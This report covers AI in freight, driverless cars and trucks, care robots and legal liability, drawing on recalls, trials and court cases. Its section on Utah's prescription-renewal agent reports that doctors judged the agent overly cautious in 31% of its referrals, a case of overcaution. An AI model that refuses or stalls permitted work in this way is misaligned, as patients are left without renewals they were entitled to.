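Delivering goods to a customer can now involve all three kinds of AI. A generative model writes a forecast or a message, an agent books stock and transport, and machines move the boxes. Different rules apply at each stage, and the rules for the machines are the strictest.

### One parcel

Suppose a care home uses 30 boxes of disposable gloves a month, but a language model at its medical wholesaler uses past orders to draft a forecast of 300. A planner who knows the home can correct the figure in seconds. If nobody does, an agent uses the forecast to reserve 300 boxes and book space on a truck. Robots then bring the gloves to a packing station, and the truck delivers them to the home, which has no room to store them.

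The costs in this table are invented, but costs usually rise in this order:

| Stage | Who or what could catch the error | Cost of putting it right |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A planner who reads it | €1 |
| Booking | Software that compares the order with earlier ones | €25 in cancellation fees |
| Packing | A worker who finds the quantity odd | €120 in labour |
| Delivery | The care home's staff | €500 for a return trip |

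If each of the first three checks catches half of the errors that reach it, and the home notices the rest, the average error costs

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 25 + 0.125 \times 120 + 0.125 \times 500 \approx 84 \text{ euros}$$

A planner who caught 90% of the errors would bring the average down to €18. The same improvement at the packing station would only bring it down to €46, because by then the wholesaler has paid for a good deal of wasted work.

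A wrong address is harder to catch than a wrong quantity. Thirty boxes of gloves look the same wherever they are going, so the packer has no reason to suspect a mistake, and the first person to notice may be a stranger at the home's old building. The best time to catch the error is at booking, when software can compare the address with the customer's record.

Agents already do some of this booking. C.H. Robinson, a large American freight broker, said in 2025 that its AI agents had carried out more than three million shipping tasks, including about a million price quotes. The rules for robots and vehicles protect the people around the machines. They wouldn't stop such an agent from ordering too many gloves, because a truck can deliver 300 unwanted boxes while obeying every traffic law.

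### Robots in the warehouse

Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in mid-2025, when it had about 1.5 million employees. The International Federation of Robotics counted roughly 103,000 professional service robots sold for transport and logistics worldwide in 2024. Most warehouse robots carry things. In Liu's example, mobile robots take over internal transport while people still pick, pack, check quality and handle exceptions.

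Whether robots make warehouses safer is disputed, and most of the evidence comes from Amazon. In 2020, the news organisation Reveal analysed internal records from 150 of the company's warehouses and found that serious injuries were about 50% more common at sites with robots than at conventional ones. For 2022, Amazon reported 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked at its robotic sites than at its conventional ones, and 18% fewer injuries that led to time off. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of injuries rising after companies introduced AI-controlled robots.

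A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran may explain part of the disagreement. They compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses and found about 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic ones but 77% more less-severe ones, so whether robotic warehouses look safer depends on which injuries one counts. Reveal called an injury serious if it led to days off or lighter duties, which includes many strains that a stricter definition would leave out. Robotic sites may also differ from conventional ones in age, size and the goods they handle, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of the robots.

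A robot can contribute to these injuries without touching anyone. At a conventional site, a picker walks between shelves, which is tiring but breaks up the work. At many robotic sites, the picker stands still, and software sends the next shelf as soon as the last one leaves. Reveal reported targets of up to 400 items an hour at such sites, compared with about 100 before. In 2024, a US Senate committee described an internal Amazon study that put the safe limit for one picking job at 1,940 repetitions in a ten-hour shift, or about one every 19 seconds. A picker handling 300 items an hour would pass that limit after about six and a half hours. Amazon disputed the committee's account and denies that it sets fixed quotas.

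Robot safety standards limit force and distance, so a warehouse can comply with them and still wear out workers' shoulders. California addresses this problem through employment law. Since 2022, large warehouse employers there have had to tell workers their quotas, and may not set quotas that keep them from taking breaks or using the toilet. The state fined Amazon $5.9 million in 2024 for failing to disclose quotas at two warehouses, and the company appealed. A regulator could also request logs of how fast the software assigned work, which would be better evidence than a written policy. Liu would go further and require companies to report where they introduce autonomous systems and how the work changes.

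### Driverless trucks

A fully loaded American truck can weigh 36 tonnes and carries about 18 times as much kinetic energy as a large car at the same speed. But its route is usually simpler than a taxi's because it runs mostly on motorways between depots.

Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks it put a non-driving observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request. It has since opened routes including Fort Worth to El Paso and Phoenix, according to TechCrunch. Its rival Kodiak started on private roads in West Texas oilfields. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners had also launched a service in Texas by October 2026.

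In September, Kodiak said its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93% complete and it would start commercial operations by the end of the year (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026)). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The percentage measures how much of the argument Kodiak had finished, not how safe the trucks are.

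California used to ban tests of autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) on public roads. Its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in April 2026 that ended the ban, and in August it gave the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak. A safety driver must sit behind the wheel, and the trucks must stay off roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less unless those roads are on the direct route. Kodiak's first freight in California was produce, which it hauls between Fresno and Los Angeles (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot* (2026)).

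*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the rules repealed days before the DMV issued the permits. The union argues that the DMV failed to study and publish the economic effects as the law requires, and that it gave too little weight to the safety of other road users. The first argument is unusual for a vehicle permit because it would make the state consider drivers' jobs before allowing a truck, even if the truck is safe.

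Some disputes come from older rules that assume every vehicle has a driver. When a truck breaks down on an American highway, federal law requires someone to place warning triangles on the road within ten minutes. Aurora wanted to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The federal trucking regulator refused in December 2024, Aurora sued, and in October 2025 the regulator granted a temporary waiver.

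Too few trucks have run without a driver to give a reliable accident rate, but one crash shows how they can fail. In April 2022, a truck that TuSimple was testing in Arizona swerved across a motorway at about 65 miles per hour and hit a concrete barrier after its system carried out a steering command that was two and a half minutes old. The people in the cab couldn't prevent the collision. Nobody was seriously hurt.

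### Delivery robots on the pavement

Some companies use robots the size of a cool box for the last few hundred metres of a delivery. Starship Technologies, one of the largest operators, had made about nine million deliveries with more than 2,700 robots by late 2025. The robots weigh far less than a car and travel at little more than walking speed, so a collision is unlikely to kill anyone.

Delivery robots can do harm by standing still. In 2019, Emily Ackerman, a student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a street in Pittsburgh when a Starship robot stopped on the dropped kerb she needed to get off the road. She was still in the street when the lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh paused the robot trial. A test of impact force would not have found this problem, and a company that counted only collisions would have no record of it.

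Rules for pavement delivery robots vary more than those for trucks. Since 2021, Pennsylvania has allowed robots weighing up to 550 pounds (250 kg) without cargo to travel on pavements at up to 12 miles per hour. San Francisco decided in 2017 to permit only a handful of robots in a few areas, and Toronto banned them from pavements in 2021. US federal crash reporting covers motor vehicles on public roads, so there are no comparable national figures for pavement robots.

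### Waymo's average

Waymo carries passengers rather than parcels, but it has published more about its safety than any other driverless service on public roads. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, and that human drivers in the same areas would have had 3.77. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the total distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

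Waymo made several adjustments to compare the two. It raised the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% are not reported to the police. It also gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data, but Waymo's own staff did much of the research.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently reached a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers used reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024, keeping only those that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash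 rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

Both comparisons use the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Deaths are also too rare for firm conclusions. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven in the US, and at that rate about three deaths would be expected over Waymo's total distance.

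### The closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into motorway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and decided on a recall.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, covers 3,871 vehicles, an estimated 100% of which have the defect. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo began sending out a correction on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June.

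Waymo cars then entered closed lanes again, eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, a car also tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and called the episodes "largely isolated".

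On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, though not from city streets, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Days later, it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet. One recall concerned how the cars handled closed lanes, and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. By the end of November, Waymo had fixed one problem and was still working on the other. For now, it deals with closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways.

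### How both can be true

The 82% figure and the freeway ban concern different things. Waymo's figure counts crashes with injuries, so it doesn't include the 11 drives into closed lanes, which involved no collision. The human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the comparison can't show whether the cars are safer than people there.

Even if the closed lanes had caused injuries, the average might have hidden them. Let $q$ be the share of miles driven near closed lanes, $r_1$ the injury rate there and $r_0$ the rate everywhere else. The overall rate is

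$$R = (1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1$$

Suppose one mile in 10,000 is near a closed lane and the cars are 100 times as dangerous there, with 67 injury crashes per million miles instead of 0.67. The overall rate rises from 0.67 to about 0.68, which is still 82% below the human rate. Passengers would hardly notice the increase, but road crews would be working where the cars are 100 times as dangerous.

The other reason is that the cars share their software. Suppose seven cars pass each of 100 lane closures. If human drivers miss the cones 1% of the time, independently of each other, about seven of the 700 will drive into a closed lane, almost always one at a time. If the software misreads one layout in 100, the expected number is still seven, but all seven cars enter the same closure. That is roughly what happened on 18 May. Shared software also makes the fault easier to correct than human drivers' mistakes,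 because one update reaches every car.

### The regulator's tools

**Permits** let a regulator allow driving only in certain places and conditions. California has separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a service to the public. It could therefore close freeways to Waymo and leave the streets open. Texas, where most driverless freight runs, requires less. Under a 2025 law, companies need state authorisation, which they can get largely by certifying that their vehicles meet the law's requirements.

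**Compulsory crash reports** give regulators evidence that companies might otherwise withhold. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. After extensive manual sorting, IIHS found that only 22% of 736 such crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to have reported them to the police. Companies don't have to report their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate those competitors' crash rates.

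**Recalls** oblige a company to describe a defect publicly and correct it. Waymo can make corrections through software, so its cars don't have to go to a garage. When it filed a recall in December 2025 over cars that stopped for school buses and then drove on too early, every affected car already had the new software (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). When cars had trouble with flooded roads in spring 2026, Waymo first tightened the weather limits on where and when they could drive, according to another NHTSA notice. But a completed recall shows only that the cars received the update. The June correction for construction zones reached the whole fleet within two weeks but did not prevent the incidents in the autumn.

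**Suspension** shifts the burden of proof to the company. Before Waymo can return to the freeways, it has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. In 2023, the DMV suspended all driverless operations of Waymo's competitor Cruise. One of Cruise's cars had dragged a pedestrian about six metres after another vehicle knocked her into its path, and the DMV said the company had not at first shown it the full video. Cruise later admitted filing a false report. Its owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business a year after the suspension.

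**A named company** is responsible for the driving. Without one, police have difficulty enforcing even basic traffic law. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead.

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only if a company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", takes responsibility for how it drives and for keeping it safe and legal after updates. A person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself while the feature is on. If no one on board is in charge of the vehicle, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey. Managers can face criminal charges if the company withholds safety information or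 gives false information, a problem California had with Cruise. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

The Act's safety principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a stricter comparison than Waymo's because it excludes drunk drivers. The government planned to allow pilot services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

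### What could work for software agents

Some of these tools work because a vehicle is a physical object. A car has a number plate, needs a road and can be in only one place at a time. Waymo can therefore say that a fault affects exactly 4,488 vehicles, and an officer can block one with a patrol car. By contrast, the wholesaler can start 1,000 copies of its booking agent in the morning and delete them by noon.

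| Tool | Could it work for software agents? |
|---|---|
| Permits by place and condition | Yes, if the limits apply to accounts, tasks and amounts instead of roads |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes, once someone defines an incident |
| Recalls | Only where the provider still controls the software |
| Suspension | Yes, by blocking access, though a banned agent can return under another account |
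| A registration number for each machine | Hardly, because copies are cheap and short-lived |
| A named responsible company | Yes |

A permit could control an agent's access to the systems it needs to enter, much as a vehicle's permit controls its access to roads. A pharmacy could accept an agent's orders for gloves but not for morphine, as brokers already reject orders above a limit. Only the riskiest tasks would need a public regulator, since no government could license every agent that books a truck.

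Incident reports would need a trigger as clear as an injury or an inflated airbag. Deleting a live database could be one, as could a payment above a set amount that the customer didn't authorise. To avoid the gap that IIHS found, regulators should also require companies to report how many actions their agents take. Companies could count actions from their logs more easily than they could count agents.

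The easiest part of the British system to copy for software agents is the requirement to name a responsible company, because it doesn't depend on hardware. The wholesaler would register as the company answerable for its booking agent, keep the agent within its limits after every update and report serious failures, regardless of who built the model. This works less well for an agent that somebody runs anonymously on a rented server, because it is harder to locate than a driverless truck.

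## What changes when AI gives care?

A warehouse can keep most people away from its robots. A care robot has to work right beside someone who may be ill, frail or confused, and who may rely on the same institution for meals, medicine and help to the toilet. Some AI in care only writes or advises, some places orders or watches over people, and some lifts, fetches or keeps them company:

| Use | Who checks the result | How fast harm arrives | Can the person object? |
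|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and advice | The clinician who signs | Days to years later, when someone relies on the error | Yes, if they read their record |
| Ordering and scheduling | A doctor, nurse or pharmacist, or nobody | Hours to weeks | Only if they know about the agent |
| Monitoring | Staff who receive the alerts | Minutes, if an alert fails | Only if they know about the sensors |
| Lifting and fetching | The carer beside the robot, if there is one | Under a second | Yes, if they can speak or pull away and the robot stops |
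| Company | Staff who look in | Weeks or months | By ignoring the robot or pushing it away |

### A mistake in the record

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Health services already use them at scale, according to *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field. Language models also draft replies to patients' messages. The review found that these drafts may reduce doctors' workload, but that some could cause harm if nobody edits them.

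The doctor who signs the note is the safeguard, much like the nurse who reads a chatbot's draft, but someone else may act on the note. If the scribe leaves out a penicillin allergy and the doctor doesn't notice, the omission has no effect until a colleague prescribes penicillin, perhaps two years later, with no reason to doubt the record. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study, one participant warned that putting AI-written histories straight into permanent records would lead to "terrible mistakes" once there were enough patients. Patients could catch some of these errors, but few read their notes closely.

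### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state waived its own rules under a programme for testing AI products. The agent can renew about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, for up to 90 days. It can't start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

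In the first phase, a licensed practitioner has to authorise every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the remaining cases, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

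That last figure is generous to the agent, because each renewal had two chances of approval. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. Utah has started an independent review. In a spring update, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits either.

In the second phase, Doctronic plans human review of only 10% of cases. If the first phase is a guide, neither doctor would approve about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the agent recommends. A 10% sample could alert Doctronic to a rising error rate, but it would include only about three of those 30, and the other 27 patients would get their drugs without a doctor's review. Many of them would come to no harm, since a doctor may withhold approval to get more information without having found anything dangerous.

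The agent can also be too careful. When it passed a case to a doctor for clinical reasons, the doctor considered this overly cautious 31% of the time. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would help patients who would otherwise run out of tablets, but it might also mean more wrong renewals. A wrong renewal usually does harm over days or weeks, so there is often time to correct it if the patient or pharmacist notices.

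Doctors object both to the agent and to how Utah set up the trial. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for an immediate suspension. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme is a doctor. The American College of Physicians (2026) asked in June for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Utah has since formed a working group with the licensing board.

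People who use Doctronic have at least chosen it and can see a doctor instead, but Mrs Novak did not choose the agent that orders her tablets.

### A robot seal and a toy seal

PARO is a robot shaped like a baby seal. It weighs about 2.5 kg, responds to touch and voice, and moves its head and flippers. Researchers have studied it in dementia care more than any other robot pet.

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested PARO, a robotic seal, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. They randomly assigned each home to the working seal, the same seal with its robotic features switched off, or usual care. Residents with either seal spent 15 minutes alone with it three times a week for ten weeks. Researchers filmed the residents and coded how long they showed pleasure, agitation and other behaviour.

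Residents looked at PARO more than at the switched-off seal, a medium-sized effect (0.61 standard deviations), and talked to it more (0.29). Compared with usual care, PARO slightly increased pleasure (0.20) and reduced agitation (0.12), but it did not clearly improve mood or agitation more than the switched-off seal did. Care staff's ratings of residents' agitation over the previous two weeks showed no difference between the groups. Perhaps PARO calmed people while they held it and the effect then wore off.

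*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026), conducted in Japan, compared one hour-long session a week with three among 85 residents of six group homes. Four or five people shared each PARO robot. After a month, carers' reported burden had fallen by 2.8 points on a 60-point scale in the three-session group and risen by 0.5 points in the one-session group. The difference in residents' symptoms between the groups was not statistically significant.

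This evidence is weaker than the Australian trial's. COVID-19 ended the study early, the groups started from different levels, and no group went without PARO. A senior care worker, who could see how often the robot came, filled in the questionnaire. One of the researchers works at the institute that developed PARO. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that PARO makes carers' work easier, but it can't show whether an ordinary soft toy would do the same.

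### Work for the staff

A fifteen-minute session with a robot seal also takes some of a carer's time, since someone has to fetch, clean and charge the robot. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months at a Japanese care home that was trying out the robot seal PARO, a lifting robot called Hug and the humanoid Pepper. The home had 80 residents, with an average age of 89, and 37 care staff. Wright found that the robots raised costs and left carers less time to talk with residents, because carers had to move, store, update and maintain the machines.

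Carers rejected Hug, the lifting robot, perhaps more firmly than the other two, even though more than 80% of them reported back pain. In *Relatives and Robots*, an interview published by AAGE, an association for the anthropology of ageing, Wright explains that they wanted to care with their own hands. One carer said the robot moved residents "like a piece of luggage". When carers lifted residents themselves, they also touched them, joked with them and put them at ease.

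These carers weren't against technology. They kept records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted. Wright also interviewed managers and staff at several other homes and found that people had largely stopped using care robots within a few months of their arrival. One home can't represent all of Japan, and newer robots may need less attention. But a company will overstate a robot's value if it counts the minutes saved on lifting and leaves out the minutes staff spend on the robot.

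### More staff, on looser contracts

Larger studies have found more favourable results. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, 26% of which used robots. Most of these robots were much simpler than a humanoid. The most common type monitored whether a resident had fallen or got out of bed.

Homes with robots had about 4% more care workers and 7% more nurses than similar homes without them. This could be because well-run homes both buy robots and keep their staff. To isolate the effect of the robots, Eggleston and colleagues used the fact that some regions planned to subsidise more robots per home than others. If the subsidies affected staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, a link between subsidies and staffing shows that the robots affected staffing.

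With this method, the estimates rose to 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. Eggleston and colleagues suggest that homes with trouble hiring were more likely to buy robots, which would make the estimates from the simple comparison too low. The large gap between the two sets of estimates could also mean that the generous regions differed in some way the study didn't account for. Homes with robots were less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

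The entire increase in staff came from part-time and temporary workers, who have fewer benefits. The survey didn't record hours worked, so a home that replaced one full-time carer with two part-timers would appear to have added staff. The study therefore doesn't show that residents got more care.

Surveys from 2020 and 2022 come closer to measuring that. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston report that homes with more robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of bed sores, but that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. These are correlations, and better homes may simply buy more robots. Still, residents who walk with a robot's help have more chances to fall than those who stay in bed, which would help explain the falls, and preventing every fall would mean taking away their freedom to move about.

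### Consent that has to be renewed

A person with dementia may welcome a robot in the morning and be frightened of it in the afternoon. Their ability to decide can vary too. In English law, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, capacity depends on whether someone can make a particular decision at the time they need to make it, so a box that a relative ticked on admission day can't settle whether a robot may lift a resident now.

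The PARO trials sought consent in two steps. Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from residents who could give it and from next of kin for the others, then asked every resident for verbal agreement before each session with a seal. Care homes could do the same with care robots, but the second step needs someone who can tell reluctance from confusion. If Mrs Novak stiffens as the robot's arms close around her, she may be refusing, in pain or just cold. Even if the robot can't ask her why, as a carer could, it should at least stop.

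A resident's dependence on care makes even a clear "yes" hard to interpret. If the only alternative to the robot is a 40-minute wait for a carer, a resident who needs the toilet will accept the robot. To give her a real choice, the home needs enough staff to respond when she refuses.

Care also produces unusually intimate data. A bedroom monitor can show when a resident goes to the toilet and whether she is becoming confused. Her family or an insurer may want to see this. The same device records how long each carer spends in the room. A sensor under the mattress that reports only "out of bed" would reveal far less than a camera and might be enough to prevent a fall.

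A companion robot such as a robotic seal comforts people partly because they become attached to it. Some residents with dementia may believe the seal is alive. In 2006, Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued that substituting robots for human company relies on deceiving people and is unethical. Others reply that carers already give dolls to people with dementia and that the comfort is real. Lawsuits over companion chatbots show that attachment can also form when users know they are talking to a machine, so labelling the system as a machine doesn't resolve concerns about attachment.

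A company can also end the relationship. In December 2024, the American firm Embodied announced that it was closing and that its children's companion robot, Moxie, would probably stop working because it relied on the company's servers. Parents had to explain this to their children. The firm later released software that let technically skilled owners keep the robot running. Before introducing a companion robot, a care home could ask for a guarantee that the robot can keep running if its maker closes.

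Some of the worst harms in care don't appear in accident reports, such as when a resident speaks to no one all day, waits an hour in wet clothes or gives up asking for help. Inspectors can count bed sores, restraints and falls, as the Japanese surveys did. They could also ask how long residents wait for help, how often they refuse a robot and how many minutes a day they spend with another person. But closer observation can be intrusive. Moyle and colleagues could measure sadness and fear because they filmed residents, while the homes in the Japanese trial didn't permit cameras.

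### The worker behind the robot's eyes

Some household robots rely on people the resident never meets. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot. When NEO can't do a chore by itself, its owner can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset looks through its cameras and controls its movements. When a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried NEO that month, an operator controlled everything the reporter saw it do. 1X said owners would have to approve these sessions and could put rooms off limits and have people blurred in the video.

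A remote operator can make a robot safer because a person knows, for example, that a hot bath can scald. Robots are still poor at this kind of judgment, called semantic safety. But video and commands take time to travel, so the robot still needs an emergency stop that works without the operator.

Privacy is a harder problem. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers in Venezuela who labelled pictures from robot vacuum cleaners had shared some of them in online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. The pictures came from iRobot test machines whose users had agreed to data collection, though several later said they felt misled. NEO's operators can also open a drawer or touch someone, which the workers labelling pictures could not do.

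The owner who agrees to let a remote operator connect may not be the person in front of the camera. Mrs Novak's son could buy a robot for her flat and accept the terms on his phone. She might then undress in front of it without knowing that a stranger was watching. England requires criminal record checks for people who provide personal care, but those checks may not cover a worker who steers a robot from another country. It would help if the robot showed a light and gave a spoken notice whenever an operator connected, kept a log of who connected, and had a button that let her end the session herself.

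### Medical device or household product?

NEO's maker sells it for chores, so it counts as a household product rather than a medical device. American and EU law both define a medical device mainly by its intended purpose, which regulators judge largely from what the manufacturer says in labels, instructions and advertising. That purpose has to be medical, such as diagnosing or treating a disease or, under EU law, compensating for a disability.

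Makers of medical devices have to show that their products are safe and work for their stated purpose, and riskier devices need more evidence. A household product has to be safe, but its maker doesn't have to prove that it improves anyone's health.

A hoist designed to lift disabled people is normally a medical device. A household humanoid that helps a frail woman out of bed does much the same job and could injure her just as badly if it dropped her. But its classification depends on the purpose for which the manufacturer sold it, and her son's asking it to help doesn't change that purpose. The manufacturer could therefore avoid the stricter rules for medical devices by advertising the robot only for laundry and dishes, even if it knows that many buyers have frail parents. Regulators can look beyond the label, but they need evidence of what the company intended.

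Whether PARO is a consumer product or a medical device also depends on what its seller claims. It would be a consumer product if sold as a toy that people enjoy stroking, but the same robotic seal becomes a medical device if the seller says it reduces agitation in people with dementia. In the United States, PARO is a Class II (medium-risk) biofeedback device, according to Inoue and colleagues. This doesn't mean that regulators have confirmed that it relieves dementia symptoms. Most Class II devices reach the market because they are similar enough to an existing product, and some biofeedback devices are exempt even from that review.

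American law regulates medical software partly according to whether a professional can check it. Some programs that advise doctors aren't medical devices, provided the doctor can review the basis for the advice and doesn't have to rely mainly on it. When an agent acts without a doctor, nobody does that review. Even so, federal regulators have signalled that they don't plan to intervene in Utah's trial, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so its safeguards depend largely on the company's agreement with the state. A participant in the interview study said that only one system based on a language model had approval as a medical device in the EU. That system uses stored documents to answer questions, and a clinician oversees it.

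### Eight hours a night

Supporters of care robots can point to Japan, which expects to be short 570,000 care workers by 2040. Machines could also take over work that injures the people who do it. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry laundry and water while the staff, who once barely knew the residents, have time to sit and talk with them.

Robots can also give people independence, as feeding robots already do for some patients who can now eat with less help. Nursing staff tend to worry most about robots that take over intimate care such as bathing and feeding, but a resident may prefer a robot's help in the bathroom to a stranger's. Both views are reasonable, and the resident should normally decide.

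Critics reply that the shortage is partly caused by low pay. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7% above the average minimum wage. Money spent on robots could have gone towards raising wages. The magazine Experience Life reports that Yong Suk Lee, who co-wrote both Japanese studies, found that homes with robots tended to employ fewer full-time experienced workers, which lowered their wage bills.

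The time that monitoring robots save care workers can be an argument for or against using them. In a Japanese government survey that Eggleston and colleagues cite, 42% of workers who had used the robots said the devices reduced their psychological burden, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits are better for a resident who wants to sleep, but a resident who is awake and lonely may lose the only conversation of the night.

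Suppose staff at a care home check each of its 80 residents three times a night, for three minutes each time. If monitors replace two of the three checks, the home saves eight hours of staff time a night. It could use those hours to give every resident six more minutes of company during the day, or it could cut a night shift. The monitors work equally well in both cases, so a safety test can't show which one the home chose.

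Staffing rules can change when AI gives care. Japanese nursing homes need at least one carer or nurse for every three residents. In 2024, the government let some residential homes that use monitoring devices and other technology go down to 0.9 for every three, provided they first show in a trial that care hasn't suffered and that the workload has fallen. Whether the trial protects residents depends on how the homes measure care. If they count falls and bed sores but not time with other people, a home could be allowed to cut staff even though its residents now spend more of the day alone.

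## Who is responsible when an AI system's action causes harm?

Suppose Mrs Novak's doctor cuts her blood-pressure dose from 10 mg to 5 mg, but her medication record still lists the old prescription alongside the new one. Her care home's AI agent orders the 10 mg tablets and enters them in the schedule. After a few days on twice the prescribed dose, she gets dizzy, falls and breaks her hip. The agent is one company's product, runs on a second company's language model and reads the record through a third company's tool. Mrs Novak has no contract with any of the three, and nobody asked her if she wanted an agent to order her medicine.

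| Party | What it knew | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model sometimes confuses similar entries in long records | Train the model further, or warn business customers |
| Product provider | Care homes would use the agent to order medicines | Block orders when a record lists two doses of one drug |
| Tool maker | The tool returned old prescriptions without an end date | Mark them as expired |
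| Care home | The doctor had changed the dose | Delete the old entry, or have a nurse check the order |

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are so fragmented that nobody has a complete view of the risk. The EU AI Act gives each role its own duties, but it relies on companies further down the chain being able to manage risks with the information they get from those further up, and that information may not be enough.

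Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. That test doesn't rule out any of the four here, because any one of them could have prevented the fall.

### What the contracts cover

A contract claim depends on whether somebody broke a promise to the person suing. Mrs Novak can bring one only against the home, which promised to look after her. The home can't excuse itself by saying that no employee saw the order. As Ayres and Balkin (2024) note in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Connecticut law lets electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" their actions.

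Contracts matter more between the companies, where they often determine who bears the loss. Business software contracts commonly cap the provider's liability at a year's fees. If the home pays €6,000 a year for the agent and owes Mrs Novak €40,000, it may have to pay €34,000 itself, even if the mistake was entirely the provider's.

*Moffatt* concerned wrong advice that Air Canada's chatbot gave about bereavement fares. According to the tribunal's summary, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including what the chatbot wrote.

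### An employee nobody can sue

Under agency law, an employer must pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. If a nurse had ordered the wrong tablets, the home would have to compensate Mrs Novak. The rule only partly fits the AI agent, though it seems natural to apply it.

Mrs Novak could sue the nurse as well as the home, and the nurse could lose her job. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* points out that AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court. The rule also normally requires that the employee did something wrong, and a program has no legal duty of its own to breach.

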